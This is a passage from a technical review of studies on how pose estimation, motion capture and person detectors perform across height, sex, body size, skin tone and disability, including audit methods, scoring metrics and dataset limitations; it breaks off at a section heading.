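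Augustine and colleagues' own results show that joint angles can be stable even when estimates of limb length are not. Angles varied by less than 3° on average between the two days, and by less than 2° between tight and loose clothing. But in tight clothing, Theia3D's estimate of the same person's thigh length differed by an average of 29 mm, or 7%, from one day to the next. The angles probably stayed stable because the estimated joint positions had shifted along the line of the thigh, which changes its length but not its direction. This error would be a serious problem for a researcher using the same recordings to compare limb lengths.

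### Children with cerebral palsy, and errors that belong to one person

Varcin and Boocock's review allows a rough comparison between healthy adults and children with cerebral palsy, two groups that walk very differently. The figures are root-mean-square differences between Theia3D and marker-based measurements of each joint's bending and straightening during walking. Each range comes from two studies.

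| Joint | Healthy adults | Children with cerebral palsy |
|---|---|---|
| Hip | 10° to 11° | 7.7° to 11.9° |
| Knee | 3.3° to 3.4° | up to 4.8° |
| Ankle | 3.4° to 6.7° | 4.9° to 6.4° |

The knee figures are slightly worse in the children, and the other two joints show no clear difference between the groups. Varcin and Boocock rate the evidence on the children as very low in quality, and different laboratories tested the two groups. The large hip figures may also have little to do with tracking, because marker systems usually set each person's zero angle from a standing pose, while Theia3D applies the same convention to everyone. The two systems can therefore disagree about a hip's angle even when both have located the hip correctly. Theia's developers describe the training data only as labelled images of people "in the wild", so nobody outside the company can check how many were children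 or had an unusual gait.

A small experiment gives better evidence that error depends on the person. Chen, Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Error Characterization of a Multi-View 3D Markerless Motion Capture System*, filmed six healthy adults, 157 to 180 cm tall, as they squatted and lunged in front of three webcams. MediaPipe Pose, a free pose estimator, typically placed joints 45 mm from their marker-measured positions. When the researchers subtracted each person's average offset at each joint, the typical distance fell to 29 mm and the average angle error fell from 6.4° to 4.6°.

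The correction worked about as well on other movements by the same person that had not been used to calculate it, but it helped less when the offsets came from other people. Part of the error was therefore specific to each person. Body shape could explain this if it affects where the software places a joint. But staff also place markers anew on every body, so some of the offset may come from errors in the marker-based reference. Six people are too few to show which physical traits matter.

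### Eleven adults, tall and short

Bak and colleagues directly tested whether physical traits affect motion capture accuracy. Seven women and four men, all healthy, stood in a laboratory at Korea University and moved one leg at a time as far as they could forwards, backwards, out to the side and across the body. Each person made 40 movements. Five colour cameras supplied video to a program built on OpenPose, while a marker system recorded the same movements. For each movement, the researchers compared the two systems' measurements of the range of the hip angle, its largest value minus its smallest.

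Bak and colleagues class the agreement as almost perfect for every participant, with coefficients from 0.870 to 0.996. The RMSEs ranged from 1.6° to 10.2°. The lowest was for a man 183 cm tall, who had the longest legs in the study, and the highest was for a woman 161 cm tall. Seven of the 11 participants had an RMSE above 5°.

| Group | People | Average RMSE | Limits of agreement around the mean error |
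|---|---|---|---|
| Below average height (171 cm) | 5 | 7.6° | ±15.2° |
| Above average height | 6 | 4.5° | ±8.5° |
| Below average leg length (88 cm) | 5 | 7.3° | ±14.2° |
| Above average leg length | 6 | 4.7° | ±9.7° |
| Normal weight (BMI 18.5 to 23) | 7 | 6.6° | ±13.4° |
| BMI of 25 or more | 3 | 4.9° | ±9.4° |

Across the 11 people, RMSE had a correlation of −0.72 with height and −0.73 with leg length, so taller people tended to get more accurate results. RMSE had almost no correlation with BMI (0.11). The 3.2° difference between the height groups is large but uncertain. With five people in one group and six in the other, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3° to 6°.

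The heavier group's good result is weak evidence about accuracy in people with obesity. Bak and colleagues call these three people obese because Korean guidelines set the threshold at a BMI of 25, but nobody in the study had a BMI of 30 or more. Two of the three were also tall men (181 and 185 cm). If height improves accuracy and weight worsens it, the two effects could have cancelled out.

### Why almost perfect agreement can hide a large error

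The coefficient in this study is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It measures how much of the variation in a set of readings comes from real differences in what the systems measured, as opposed to disagreement between the systems. If both systems scatter equally around the true value, then approximately

ICC = V / (V + d²/2)

where V is the variance of the true values and d is the root-mean-square difference between the systems. The same disagreement produces a high coefficient if the true values are spread widely and a low one if they are close together.

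Bak and colleagues calculated each person's coefficient over all 40 movements, which differ in range: a hip, for example, swings much further forwards than backwards. Their published figures imply that one person's ranges typically had a standard deviation of around 20°. The table compares this spread with that of a single kind of movement, for which the standard deviation might be 5°.

| Difference between systems (d) | ICC if true ranges vary by 20° | ICC if true ranges vary by 5° |
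|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.995 | 0.93 |
| 5° | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 10° | 0.89 | 0.33 |

The middle column nearly reproduces the study's results. An error of 10° in a person's hip angles gives a coefficient of 0.89, and an error of 2° gives 0.995. Both coefficients look excellent, although the first error is five times the second. Chougule and colleagues warn of the same problem with ordinary correlations. In one jumping study they reviewed, the software's curves had a correlation above 0.98 with the marker curves, but its hip angles had an RMSE of 8° to 9°.

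### Height or sex?

All five people in the shorter group were women, and all four men were in the taller group. The women's RMSEs averaged nearly 7°, and the men's averaged 4.3°. Bak and colleagues found no significant difference between the sexes, but with so few people the test could have detected only a very large difference.

The two women in the taller group were 171 and 174 cm tall, and their RMSEs of 5.5° and 4.1° were closer to the men's than to the shorter women's. This suggests that height matters more than sex, but the evidence comes from only two people, and the study had no short men for comparison.

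Leg length can explain only part of the gap. It averaged about 82 cm in the shorter group and 93 cm in the taller one. The arctangent formula for limb length therefore predicts errors about 13% larger in the shorter group, or roughly 5.0° instead of 4.5°, but the actual figure was 7.6°.

Bak and colleagues suggest that shorter people also fill less of the camera image, which gives the software less detail to work with. Another possible explanation is that the two systems measured slightly different angles. The marker system measured the thigh against a fixed axis of the room, while the video program measured it against a line from the hips to the shoulders. Leaning back by 5° while lifting a leg changes the video angle by 5° but doesn't change the marker angle. If the shorter participants leaned more, the software could appear less accurate for them because of how they moved.

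The marker system used as the reference might also be more accurate for one sex. It estimated the hip joint's position from the width between two bony points on the pelvis, using the same multipliers for everyone, although male and female pelvises differ in shape. Bak and colleagues kept only the joint angles, not the joint positions, so they couldn't trace the disagreement to either system. Their evidence that the error was larger in shorter people is fairly good for a pilot study. Separating the possible causes would require testing short men and tall women and recording their joint positions.

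### Tracking shoulders at a BMI above 35

Before researchers can test video software on people with obesity, they need markers that work on people with obesity. Participants in Lang and Abiara's shoulder-blade study had BMIs from 35 to 53, with an average of 42. The highest average BMI in comparable earlier studies was 28.

The study's 14° limit on the smallest detectable change sounds much looser than the limits above but comes from the same 5°. If repeated measurements of an unchanged angle have a standard error of 5°, the difference between two of them has a standard error of √2 × 5°. The smallest change that a clinic could distinguish from measurement error, with 95% confidence, is then

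1.96 × √2 × 5° = 13.9°

A patient's shoulder-blade angle could thus change by 10° between visits, and a system that met the limit might be unable to show it.

Lang and Abiara also compared two ways of locating the shoulder blade under the skin. In single calibration, an assessor finds three bony points on it while the arm hangs down. In double calibration, the assessor finds them again with the arm fully raised, and the software interpolates between the two positions as the arm moves. The extra step allows for skin and fat shifting over the bone.

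Single and double calibration were about equally repeatable, but single calibration gave lower angles for the upward rotation of the shoulder blade, especially when the arm was high. Because the results differed, at least one method must have been inaccurate despite being repeatable. Earlier studies favour double calibration, but Lang and Abiara had no direct view of the bone, so they could not determine which method was more accurate for this group.

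Body size may also change how people move. In earlier studies with similar tasks, such as combing hair, slimmer participants sometimes raised their arms to 120°, whereas this group seldom raised theirs above 90°. Since markers tend to be less reliable when the arm is high, comparing the average error over the whole task could make them seem more accurate on the heavier group than they are. Lang and Abiara avoided this by comparing angles at fixed arm heights. They had difficulty recruiting participants, which is one reason such studies are rare.

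### Measuring error on rendered people

No volunteer can repeat a jump exactly in a different skin. A computer can render the same jump with any skin tone, clothing or background, and the researcher knows the true position of every joint without having to trust markers. Tests of this kind commonly use two measures:

- Joint-angle error: the average of |estimated angle − true angle| over all joints and video frames.
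- Aligned joint-position error: the average distance between estimated and true joint positions, after the researcher has shifted, rotated and resized the estimated skeleton to fit the true one as closely as possible.

With p for a joint's true position and q for its estimated position, the aligned error at one joint is

| s × R × q + t − p |

where s is the resizing factor, R the rotation and t the shift. Alignment is useful when the software can't tell where in the room a person is standing, but it also forgives errors in body size. If a program reconstructs a woman of 150 cm as a woman of 170 cm with the right pose and proportions, her aligned error is zero. A program that gave every adult the same height could therefore score well. To catch this, a study needs a separate scale error, which compares the estimated and true sizes of the body segments.

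### Seven bodies in ten skin tones

In *Diversity matters*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kleene (2025) measured all three errors. Kleene tested a neural network that other researchers had trained on rendered videos of 42 people. The people's movements came from real recordings, and their bodies from a successor to the SMPL body model. In the training videos, all the women had the same skin tone, all the men shared a different one, and the room was always the same.

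Kleene tested the network on seven other people making 21 kinds of movement, from pointing to crawling. The same 146 performances appeared in three test sets.

| Test set | Joint-angle error | Aligned position error | Scale error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, clothes and room as in training | 6.1° | 28 mm | 3.0% |
| Skin tones drawn at random from the ten Monk tones | 6.7° | 33 mm | 3.6% |
| Random Monk tones, plus new clothing patterns and room colours | 7.1° | 35 mm | 4.0% |

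Changing only skin tone, with the same body, pose and lighting, raised the average angle error by 0.6°, and all three errors rose significantly. Unfamiliar skin tones are the most likely cause.

Which tones suffered most is less clear. With all three sets combined, the angle error ranged from 5.9° for the male training tone to 8.6° for the lightest Monk tone, and the darkest had the second-highest error. Kleene attributes this pattern to the middle tones' resemblance to the training tones. But when only skin tone varied, the darkest tone did no worse than the training tones:

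| Skin tone | Angle error, all three sets | Angle error, only skin tone varied |
|---|---|---|
| The two training tones | 5.9° and 6.2° | 5.9° and 6.2° |
| Lightest Monk tone | 8.6° (34 videos) | 7.5° (11 videos) |
| The eight tones between | 6.3° to 7.0° | 5.5° to 7.3° |
| Darkest Monk tone | 7.3° (18 videos) | 6.1° (8 videos) |

In the restricted comparison, the differences between tones were significant for the scale error alone.

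With so few videos per tone, chance differences in which movements they show can affect the average error. Crawling had an average angle error of 10.7° and pointing 4.8°, so replacing one pointing video with a crawling video would raise the average of 11 videos by about half a degree. A tracking failure in a single video can also raise the average. The jogging videos' errors had a standard deviation of 6.1°, against 3° or less for every other movement, which suggests that tracking failed in at least one of them. The errors for the lightest skin tone, the yellow floor and the orange wall also vary unusually widely, so one bad video may have raised all these averages.

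Kleene's design made it possible to control for the mix of movements. Every video in one set has a counterpart in the others with the same person and performance, so Kleene could have subtracted the error in one video from the error in its counterpart. The statistical tests in the thesis instead treat the videos as unrelated, which makes a real effect of skin tone harder to detect.

The angle error was also 1.4° higher when the window blinds were yellow instead of the familiar blue, which suggests that the network had trouble with unfamiliar images in general, not just unfamiliar skin tones. Its training images showed only two skin tones and one room, so these results can't show how large the errors would be in software trained on a wide range of photographs.

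The thesis also reports that angle error rose slightly with BMI, with a correlation of 0.15, so BMI would account for about 2% of the variation. This correlation is statistically significant only if the 438 videos are treated as independent observations, but they show just seven people. The average errors for those seven don't show this rise either. The woman with the highest BMI, 32.8, had an average error of 6.2°, below the overall average of 6.6°. The correlation between the seven people's average errors and their listed BMIs is about −0.2, so one of the tables probably contains a mistake.

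Rendered bodies also lack much of what makes real bodies hard to measure. Their skin and fat don't move over the skeleton, so Kleene expects the experiment to understate the effect of weight. All the clothing was skin-tight. The women and men shared one male skeleton, which both drove the rendered bodies and provided the correct answers. If the network misplaced women's joints because it relied on male proportions, the test would not have detected the error. The small difference between the sexes (6.8° for women, 6.4° for men) is therefore weak evidence that the network would work equally well on real women.

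### Generated photographs

Image generators can produce more realistic people than a simple rendering, but with somewhat less control. Kister, Sárándi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Pose Estimators Ready for the Open World?*, trained a generator that takes a three-dimensional pose and a text description. They made pairs of images with the same pose, starting noise and description, except for one trait in the description. One image might show a young man in a gym and the other a young woman in the same gym.

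They ran nine versions of popular pose estimators on pairs built from 1,500 poses. A pair counted as degraded if the largest error at any joint, after alignment, was more than 50 mm worse in the changed image than in the original. Looking at the worst joint makes sense for robots and cars, where one misplaced arm can matter more than a small average error. The results for four of the estimators were:

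| Estimator | Average aligned error on the original images | Degraded by a change in gender, age or ethnicity | Degraded by a change of clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLF-L | 68 mm | 13.5% | 22.6% |
| HMR 2.0 | 75 mm | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| PyMAF-X | 84 mm | 5.4% | 14.6% |
| BEDLAM-CLIFF | 84 mm | 15.6% | 23.4% |

NLF-L had the lowest average error of the nine estimators, but changes in personal traits disrupted its estimates about two and a half times as often as they disrupted HMR 2.0's. Choosing between the two by average accuracy would therefore have favored the less consistent one. Clothing affected every estimator more than personal traits did, and long coats caused particular problems. Among the personal traits, gender had the largest effect.

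BEDLAM-CLIFF did poorly even though its training images, all of computer-generated people, deliberately included a wide range of skin tones. Variety in the training images evidently wasn't enough. HMR 2.0 and the larger version of SMPLer-X did better with large models and large amounts of data. PyMAF-X did well with much less data, which Kister and colleagues attribute to a step that repeatedly checks the estimated body against the image.

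The generated pairs are less controlled than the rendered ones. A generator given the word "woman" instead of "man" may also change the hair, the body shape and the cut of the shirt, so the measured effect of gender includes whatever the generator associates with it. Random differences between two images will also push some pairs over the 50 mm threshold, so the percentages are more useful for comparing estimators than for estimating real failure rates.

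Quality control may have hidden some failures. Kister and colleagues discarded a pair if OpenPose couldn't detect the intended pose in either image. This removes badly drawn people, but also well-drawn people whose poses OpenPose fails to detect. If OpenPose fails more often on one group, this filter will discard many of that group's hardest images, and the disparity will look smaller in the remaining pairs.

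### Synthetic training data for wheelchair users

Synthetic people can also fill gaps in training data. Huang, Pei and colleagues (2024) tried this in *WheelPose* for wheelchair users, whom existing pose estimators handle badly. In their examples, a widely used program placed both of a man's shins on his hand and failed to detect a dancer in a wheelchair. They cite a survey of 704 public movement datasets that found none with disabled people playing sport, making art or going about everyday life. This is partly because a wheelchair may not fit easily into a motion capture rig and some standard poses may be dangerous for people with motor impairments.

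The researchers started with 100 recorded movements from a general library and 100 that a program generated from text descriptions. They fixed the legs of a virtual person to a wheelchair and added smooth random variations of up to 10° at each leg joint so that the legs wouldn't look frozen. Human evaluators reviewed the movements for realism. A game engine then placed the figures in front of random backgrounds and produced sets of 70,000 labelled images.

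This method avoids the guesswork of labelling hidden joints, because the game engine knows exactly where a hip behind an armrest is.

When Huang and colleagues trained existing pose estimators further on these images, the estimators got better at detecting people and placing their joints. The test used a new collection of images of wheelchair users, which makes the result more persuasive than if it had used more synthetic people. But the arm and trunk movements in the training images came from a general library, not from wheelchair users, who may push, reach and balance differently. The virtual bodies also all had four limbs. Huang and colleagues interviewed two people with limb loss and concluded that deleting a few keypoints from the model would not be enough to represent them.

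## Audits of pose estimators and person detectors on photographs

Most pose estimators work on ordinary photographs and video, where nobody controls the lighting, the clothing or the pose. To find out whether the software performs worse on some people than others, researchers run it on many photographs, label the people in them by group and report the results for each group. They call this disaggregated evaluation.

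The practice spread after *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, the programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men, but their error rates for darker-skinned women exceeded 30%. Separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people would have understated the error rates for darker-skinned women. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a document that developers publish with a model to report its test results for relevant groups.

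### Scoring a skeleton

A gender classifier's answer is right or wrong, but a pose estimator can be slightly wrong at each of 17 keypoints. The usual score, object keypoint similarity (OKS), comes from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a large collection of web photographs that computer-vision researchers released in 2014. For one person,

OKS = (1/n) × Σ exp[ −dᵢ² / (2 × A × kᵢ²) ]

The sum runs over the n keypoints that annotators marked. For each one, dᵢ is the distance in pixels between the software's point and the annotator's, A is the area inside the person's outline in pixels, and kᵢ is a tolerance for that kind of keypoint. The score is 1 when every software point matches the annotator's exactly.

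COCO bases its tolerances on measured disagreement among annotators. Annotators disagree much more about the position of hips than of eyes, so the tolerance k is 0.214 for a hip and 0.05 for an eye. If a person covers 10,000 pixels, a 10-pixel error reduces the eye's term in the sum to 0.14 but the hip's only to 0.90.

Dividing by A makes the score fair to people at different distances, because someone close to the camera covers more pixels and gets a larger allowance for error. It also gives heavier people a larger allowance. If two people are equally tall in the picture but one covers 10,000 pixels and the other 14,000, and the software misplaces a hip by 20 pixels on both, the hip's term is 0.65 for the first person and 0.73 for the second. An audit that compared body types by OKS would therefore understate the errors on larger bodies, and it would allow the most error at the hip, where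 soft tissue is most likely to hide the joint.

To score a whole set of photographs, the researcher picks a threshold and counts a skeleton as correct if its OKS reaches it. The researcher then sorts the skeletons by the software's own confidence and works down the list, calculating at each step

- precision = correct skeletons so far / all skeletons so far
- recall = correct skeletons so far / all people in the photographs

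Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this over ten OKS thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. A skeleton with an OKS of 0.82 counts as correct at the first seven thresholds and wrong at the last three. The score runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 in many papers.

### Three pose estimators on 657 photographs

The first obstacle to such an audit was a lack of demographic labels. LaChance, Thong and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study in Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed 20 well-known pose datasets for Sony AI and found no such labels for 17 of them. Human3.6M included gender but showed only 11 actors. Other researchers had added labels for perceived gender and skin tone to COCO, which also covered a dataset derived from it, but these labels were only for research use. None of the 20 datasets recorded height, weight,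 pregnancy or disability.

COCO was by far the most widely used dataset, so LaChance and colleagues labelled part of it themselves. From 5,000 photographs they kept the 919 that showed only one person, reasonably large in the frame. They then dropped 262 in which they couldn't judge the person's age, gender or skin tone, for instance when only a hand was visible or the person faced away. Of the remaining 657 people, 394 were lighter-skinned men and 57 had darker skin, including 17 women.

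The audit tested three pose estimators on these photographs: OpenPose, Google's MoveNet, and the older PoseNet. Each picture was cropped around the person, so the scores reflect how well the software placed the joints, not whether it detected the person.

| Group | Photographs | OpenPose (mAP) | MoveNet (mAP) | PoseNet (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 657 | 79.3 | 77.1 | 55.9 |
| Women | 223 | 78.2 | 75.9 | 57.1 |
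| Men | 434 | 79.9 | 77.9 | 55.3 |
| Aged 18 or under | 116 | 80.3 | 80.4 | 59.1 |
| 19 to 30 | 261 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 51.5 |
| 31 to 50 | 224 | 78.2 | 75.3 | 59.1 |
| 51 or over | 56 | 78.2 | 79.6 | 61.4 |
| Lighter skin | 600 | 79.3 | 77.1 | 56.8 |
| Darker skin | 57 | 78.7 | 77.4 | 47.0 |
| Darker-skinned women | 17 | 78.4 | 76.9 | 48.3 |

OpenPose and MoveNet scored about two points higher on men than on women, and their scores differed by less than a point between skin tones. PoseNet scored slightly higher on women than on men, and almost ten points lower on darker skin than on lighter skin. OpenPose scored best on people aged 19 to 30, the age group on which PoseNet scored worst.

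LaChance and colleagues then checked how much these gaps depended on which photographs were in each group. For skin tone, they drew 57 of the 600 lighter-skinned people at random, compared their score with that of the 57 darker-skinned people, and repeated this 100 times. With OpenPose and MoveNet, the disparity could be large in either direction, depending on the draw. Photographs vary a lot in difficulty. A surfer crouching in spray is harder than somebody waiting for a bus, so a few extra surfers can move the score of a group of 57.

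Each draw used the same 57 darker-skinned people, so only the comparison group varied. But the draws show how far a score based on 57 photographs can move by chance, and the score for darker skin comes from a single sample of that size. PoseNet's ten-point gap is harder to attribute to chance than the others, though it too should be tested on a second set of photographs.

These results cover software from 2018 to 2022. The photographs were probably easier than average, because excluding people whose traits were hard to judge also excludes many who had turned away or were mostly out of the frame.

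### When software guesses the labels

To save time, LaChance and colleagues first labeled the photographs with software. They used Amazon's Rekognition service for gender and age, and one of Sony's own programs to estimate skin tone from the individual typology angle. Three of the researchers then checked every picture by eye. They report changing 22.4% of the gender labels and 31.1% of the age labels. Sony AI's *Exposing Limitations in Fairness Evaluations* (2023), a summary of the same work, gives more than 30% for both and up to 70% for skin tone. The two accounts can't both be right about gender, but even the lowest of these error rates is too high for an audit.

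Mislabelling distorts results most for small groups. Suppose a program gets skin tone wrong for 10% of the people in each group, in a sample of 600 lighter-skinned and 57 darker-skinned people. It moves about 60 lighter-skinned people into the darker group and about 6 darker-skinned people into the lighter group. The group labelled darker then has 111 members, fewer than half of whom have darker skin, so the audit will find less than half of the true gap.

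Google's model card for MoveNet used the same 919 photographs, with labels from internal software that it did not publish. Those labels showed a much milder imbalance in skin tone than the ten to one that LaChance and colleagues counted by hand.

Model cards are often the only group-level results a user can find. ml5's *BodyPose Model Card* (2025), written for users of a beginners' programming library, summarises two of them. MoveNet's card reports differences of under 5% between most groups by gender, age and skin tone on COCO, and between all groups on a private set of fitness videos. The card for BlazePose, the model behind MediaPipe Pose, gives gaps for three versions of different size:

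| BlazePose version | Men and women | Best and worst of six skin tones | Average and worst of 14 world regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1.1% | 5.7% | 4.8% |
| Full | 2.2% | 7.0% | 4.8% |
| Lite | 3.1% | 7.3% | 6.5% |

The lite version has the widest gaps, and it suits cheap phones because it needs the least computing power. Both cards describe their models as performing fairly. But a gap of 7 points is more serious when errors are rare. If a model places 95% of joints correctly in its best group and 88% in its worst, its error rate is more than twice as high in the worst group. ml5's summaries of the two cards include no results by body size.

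### A dataset made for audits

Sony AI then collected photographs specifically for audits. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, November 2025) introduced the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Contractors recruited adults, who sent in photographs of themselves, agreed to their use and were paid. Participants stated their age, pronouns and ancestry, and picked their skin tone from six colours matched to the Fitzpatrick types. Annotators marked each body's outline, 33 keypoints on the body and a box around it. Other labels cover pose, lighting, scene and contact with other people.

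About 45% of FHIBE's images come from Africa, compared with 3% of COCO's. FHIBE's terms of use forbid developers from training ordinary models on it, because a model trained on the test photographs would appear more accurate than it is.

The dataset was expensive to build and still has gaps. The images cost about $308,500, and checking, legal services and a data platform cost another $450,000, or roughly $74 per published image excluding salaries. The team removed 3,848 images because it suspected that the contributor was not the person shown. Older people were harder to recruit, so contractors offered more for their photographs, which may have tempted some contributors to submit pictures of other people. Only 484 of the images used in the pose tests show people aged 60 or over.

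The skin tone labels were also the least reliable. When specialists relabelled 500 images, they agreed with the contractors' label for apparent skin tone about half the time, compared with 80% or more for body pose.

### Pose estimation results near the ceiling

The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025) gives results for three pose estimators, all trained on COCO. The score is the share of keypoints that the estimator placed within half a head length of the annotator's point.

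| Group | Images | Simple Baseline | HRNet | ViTPose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She/her | 5,037 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| He/him | 5,825 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Darkest skin tone | 3,151 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Lightest skin tone | 533 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 6,057 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Aged 60 or over | 484 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| African ancestry | 5,249 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
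| European ancestry | 929 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Oceanian ancestry | 96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Every group except the one in the last row scores between 0.98 and 1.00, including the skin tones, ages and ancestries that the table leaves out. The 96 Oceanian images probably show about twenty people, since the version of FHIBE cropped to faces has 55 Oceanian images of 11 people. Programs that detect people or trace their outlines also did worst on these images, so the images may simply be harder.

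The scores are similar across groups, but the test is lenient. An adult's head is about 23 cm from chin to crown, so a keypoint can be 11 cm off and still count as correct. An 11 cm error at the knee would tilt a 40 cm thigh by 15 degrees. If a program misplaced knees by 1 cm in thin people and by 8 cm in heavy people, both groups would score 1.00. The results therefore show that gross failures are rare in all the groups tested, which is what a fall alarm needs, but they can't show whether joint angles are equally accurate across groups.

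Leniency also affects how pose estimation compares with the other tasks in the study. Xiang and colleagues measured the gap between the best and worst group as

D = 1 − (median score of the worst group / median score of the best group)

Across all the tasks, older people and people with darker skin or African ancestry appeared more often among the worst-served groups. But none of the 50 largest gaps between intersectional subgroups were in pose estimation, and most were in face detection or analysis. If nearly every image gets a perfect pose score, the median is 1 in each group and D is zero, however the smaller errors are distributed.

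Medians can also exaggerate differences between groups. A person detector's score for one person in one image is the share of ten thresholds that the detection passes, so it moves in steps of 0.1. For the detector Faster R-CNN, the supplement lists a median gap of 0.10 between skin types II and V, which is a single step, although both groups have a mean score of 0.91.

### Two datasets that disagree about skin tone

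Before software can place anyone's joints in a crowded photograph, it usually has to find the people. A person detector draws a box around each one, and researchers score the box by its overlap with the correct one:

intersection over union = area the boxes share / area they cover together

They count a person as found if this ratio reaches a threshold. Average recall is the share of people found, averaged over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

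Xiang and colleagues ran four detectors on two datasets, FHIBE and FACET, and got opposite results. FACET, a fairness dataset that Meta released in 2023, has about 32,000 images of 50,000 people. Annotators judged each person's skin tone on the Monk scale.

| Detector | FHIBE, lightest skin | FHIBE, darkest skin | FACET, lightest skin | FACET, darkest skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
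| Faster R-CNN | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| DDOD | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The programs are the same, so the difference must come from the photographs or the labels. The labels may account for part of it, because FACET's annotators could give one person several skin tones. Judging from the counts in the supplement, the average person appears in nearly three of the ten groups, which makes differences between the groups harder to detect.

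An audit's result also depends on the photographs, because the groups differ in more than skin tone. Suppose a detector finds 95% of people who are fully visible and 75% of people who are partly hidden, whatever their skin tone. If 90% of the darker-skinned people in a dataset are fully visible but only 80% of the lighter-skinned people are, the detector will find 93% of the first group and 91% of the second. If those proportions are swapped, it will find a larger share of the lighter-skinned people. Visibility is a confounder here, meaning that it differs between the groups and also affects the error.

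FHIBE's many labels let researchers look for such confounders. Xiang and colleagues fitted models that predict the detection score from everything known about each image, and found that body pose, contact with other people, the shape of the picture and the number of visible keypoints all helped predict it. Faster R-CNN's median score was 30% lower for people hugging than for people on their own, probably because two overlapping bodies are hard to separate.

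For Faster R-CNN, they compared skin tones only among images with many visible keypoints and found no significant difference. Lighter-skinned people may have been partly hidden more often, in which case skin tone has nothing to do with the errors. Or the detector may be equally accurate across skin tones when the whole body is visible but not when part of it is hidden, which would mean a real disparity in crowded streets. Distinguishing these explanations would require the same comparison among partly hidden people.

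The difference between countries has a clearer explanation. Programs that trace people's outlines did about 11% better on images from Angola than on images from Morocco. The Angolan images had a median of 30 visible keypoints, against 25 for the Moroccan ones, and showed people closer to the camera and nearer the centre. An auditor with only nationality labels might have mistakenly attributed the difference to nationality itself.

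Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, removed difficult images before comparing groups, to limit confounding. They started from a standard set of face-detection photographs, dropped every image with an extremely blurred, hidden or tiny face, and had one person label the rest by perceived ethnicity and sex. A detector they trained on the remaining 16,256 images still did notably worse on Black people's faces, which extreme blur can't explain. But if a detector fails one group mainly when its members are partly hidden, this kind of filter removes much of the evidence.

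Rendering gives more control, as in Kleene's experiment with seven bodies in ten skin tones. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) similarly tested programs that name what a person in a video is doing. When only the skin colour of computer-generated people changed and their movement stayed identical, some popular programs gave significantly different results, which pose and visibility can't have caused. But the test concerns the naming of actions, and a program can place every joint correctly and still name the wrong action.

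### Pedestrians

Detection failures matter most in cars that use cameras to avoid people. In 2019 Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern sorted pedestrians in American driving footage into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups and found that standard detectors did worse on the darker-skinned group. They concluded that neither time of day nor occlusion (something blocking the view) explained the gap. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, describe the finding as 2.8% lower precision on darker skin in low light, which fits poorly with the 2019 conclusion about time of day.

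In a study that first appeared in 2023, Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on driving photographs they had labelled by hand. The miss rate, the share of pedestrians a detector fails to find, was 1.19% higher for women than for men, and the biases were stronger at night. The detectors also missed children more often than adults. Martim Brandao had already found this pattern in 2019, with detectors missing children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often.

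A child at the same distance as an adult covers fewer pixels, so some of this gap may be due to height. These audits are among the few that provide any evidence on stature, but they can't separate its effect from those of other differences between children and adults, such as how they move and where they stand. The cause matters to engineers because a sharper camera would help with small figures, while more photographs of children might not.

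Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured how much pose and occlusion affect pedestrian detection. They did not compare demographic groups, but their work helps to judge the studies that did. They ran eight detectors on street scenes from 31 European cities, with 194,909 pedestrians whose joints annotators had already marked. They used simple rules to turn the joint positions into labels. For example, a pedestrian had aligned legs if both knees were nearly straight and the legs were close together.

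With a moderate confidence threshold, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The table shows how much each condition raised the miss rate.

| Condition | Increase in miss rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A hip, knee or ankle is hidden | 21.1 |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist is hidden | 12.2 |
| An eye, an ear or the nose is hidden | 4.7 |
| Legs aligned, compared with apart or bent | 6.8 |
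| Seen from the side, compared with from behind | 6.3 |
| Both arms fairly straight, compared with an elbow bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side, compared with from the front | 3.0 |

Several of these differences are larger than the reported gaps by gender or skin tone. If one group's ankles were hidden 10 percentage points more often than another's, perhaps because more cars park where its members live, that alone could produce a gap of about two points. A study that reports a disparity of this size without checking for occlusion has not shown that skin tone or gender caused it, although people in the affected group would still face the higher risk.

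Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their tests using only figures more than 110 pixels tall, and the results hardly changed. So the effects of pose don't come only from distant pedestrians.

One audit of pedestrian detectors reports that the more accurate detectors were generally less biased, which is true in percentage points. The best one, Cascade R-CNN, missed 5.6% of pedestrians, and its miss rate was 1.7 points higher for people with aligned legs than for others. MGAN missed 41.9%, with a gap of 10.5 points. But these figures imply that both detectors missed people with aligned legs about 30% more often than other people, so Cascade R-CNN is no less biased in relative terms, although it is much safer for everyone.

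The finding about hips and legs is a reason to test detectors on wheelchair users, whose chairs may partly hide their lower bodies. The study had no labels for wheelchair users.

### An audit by body shape

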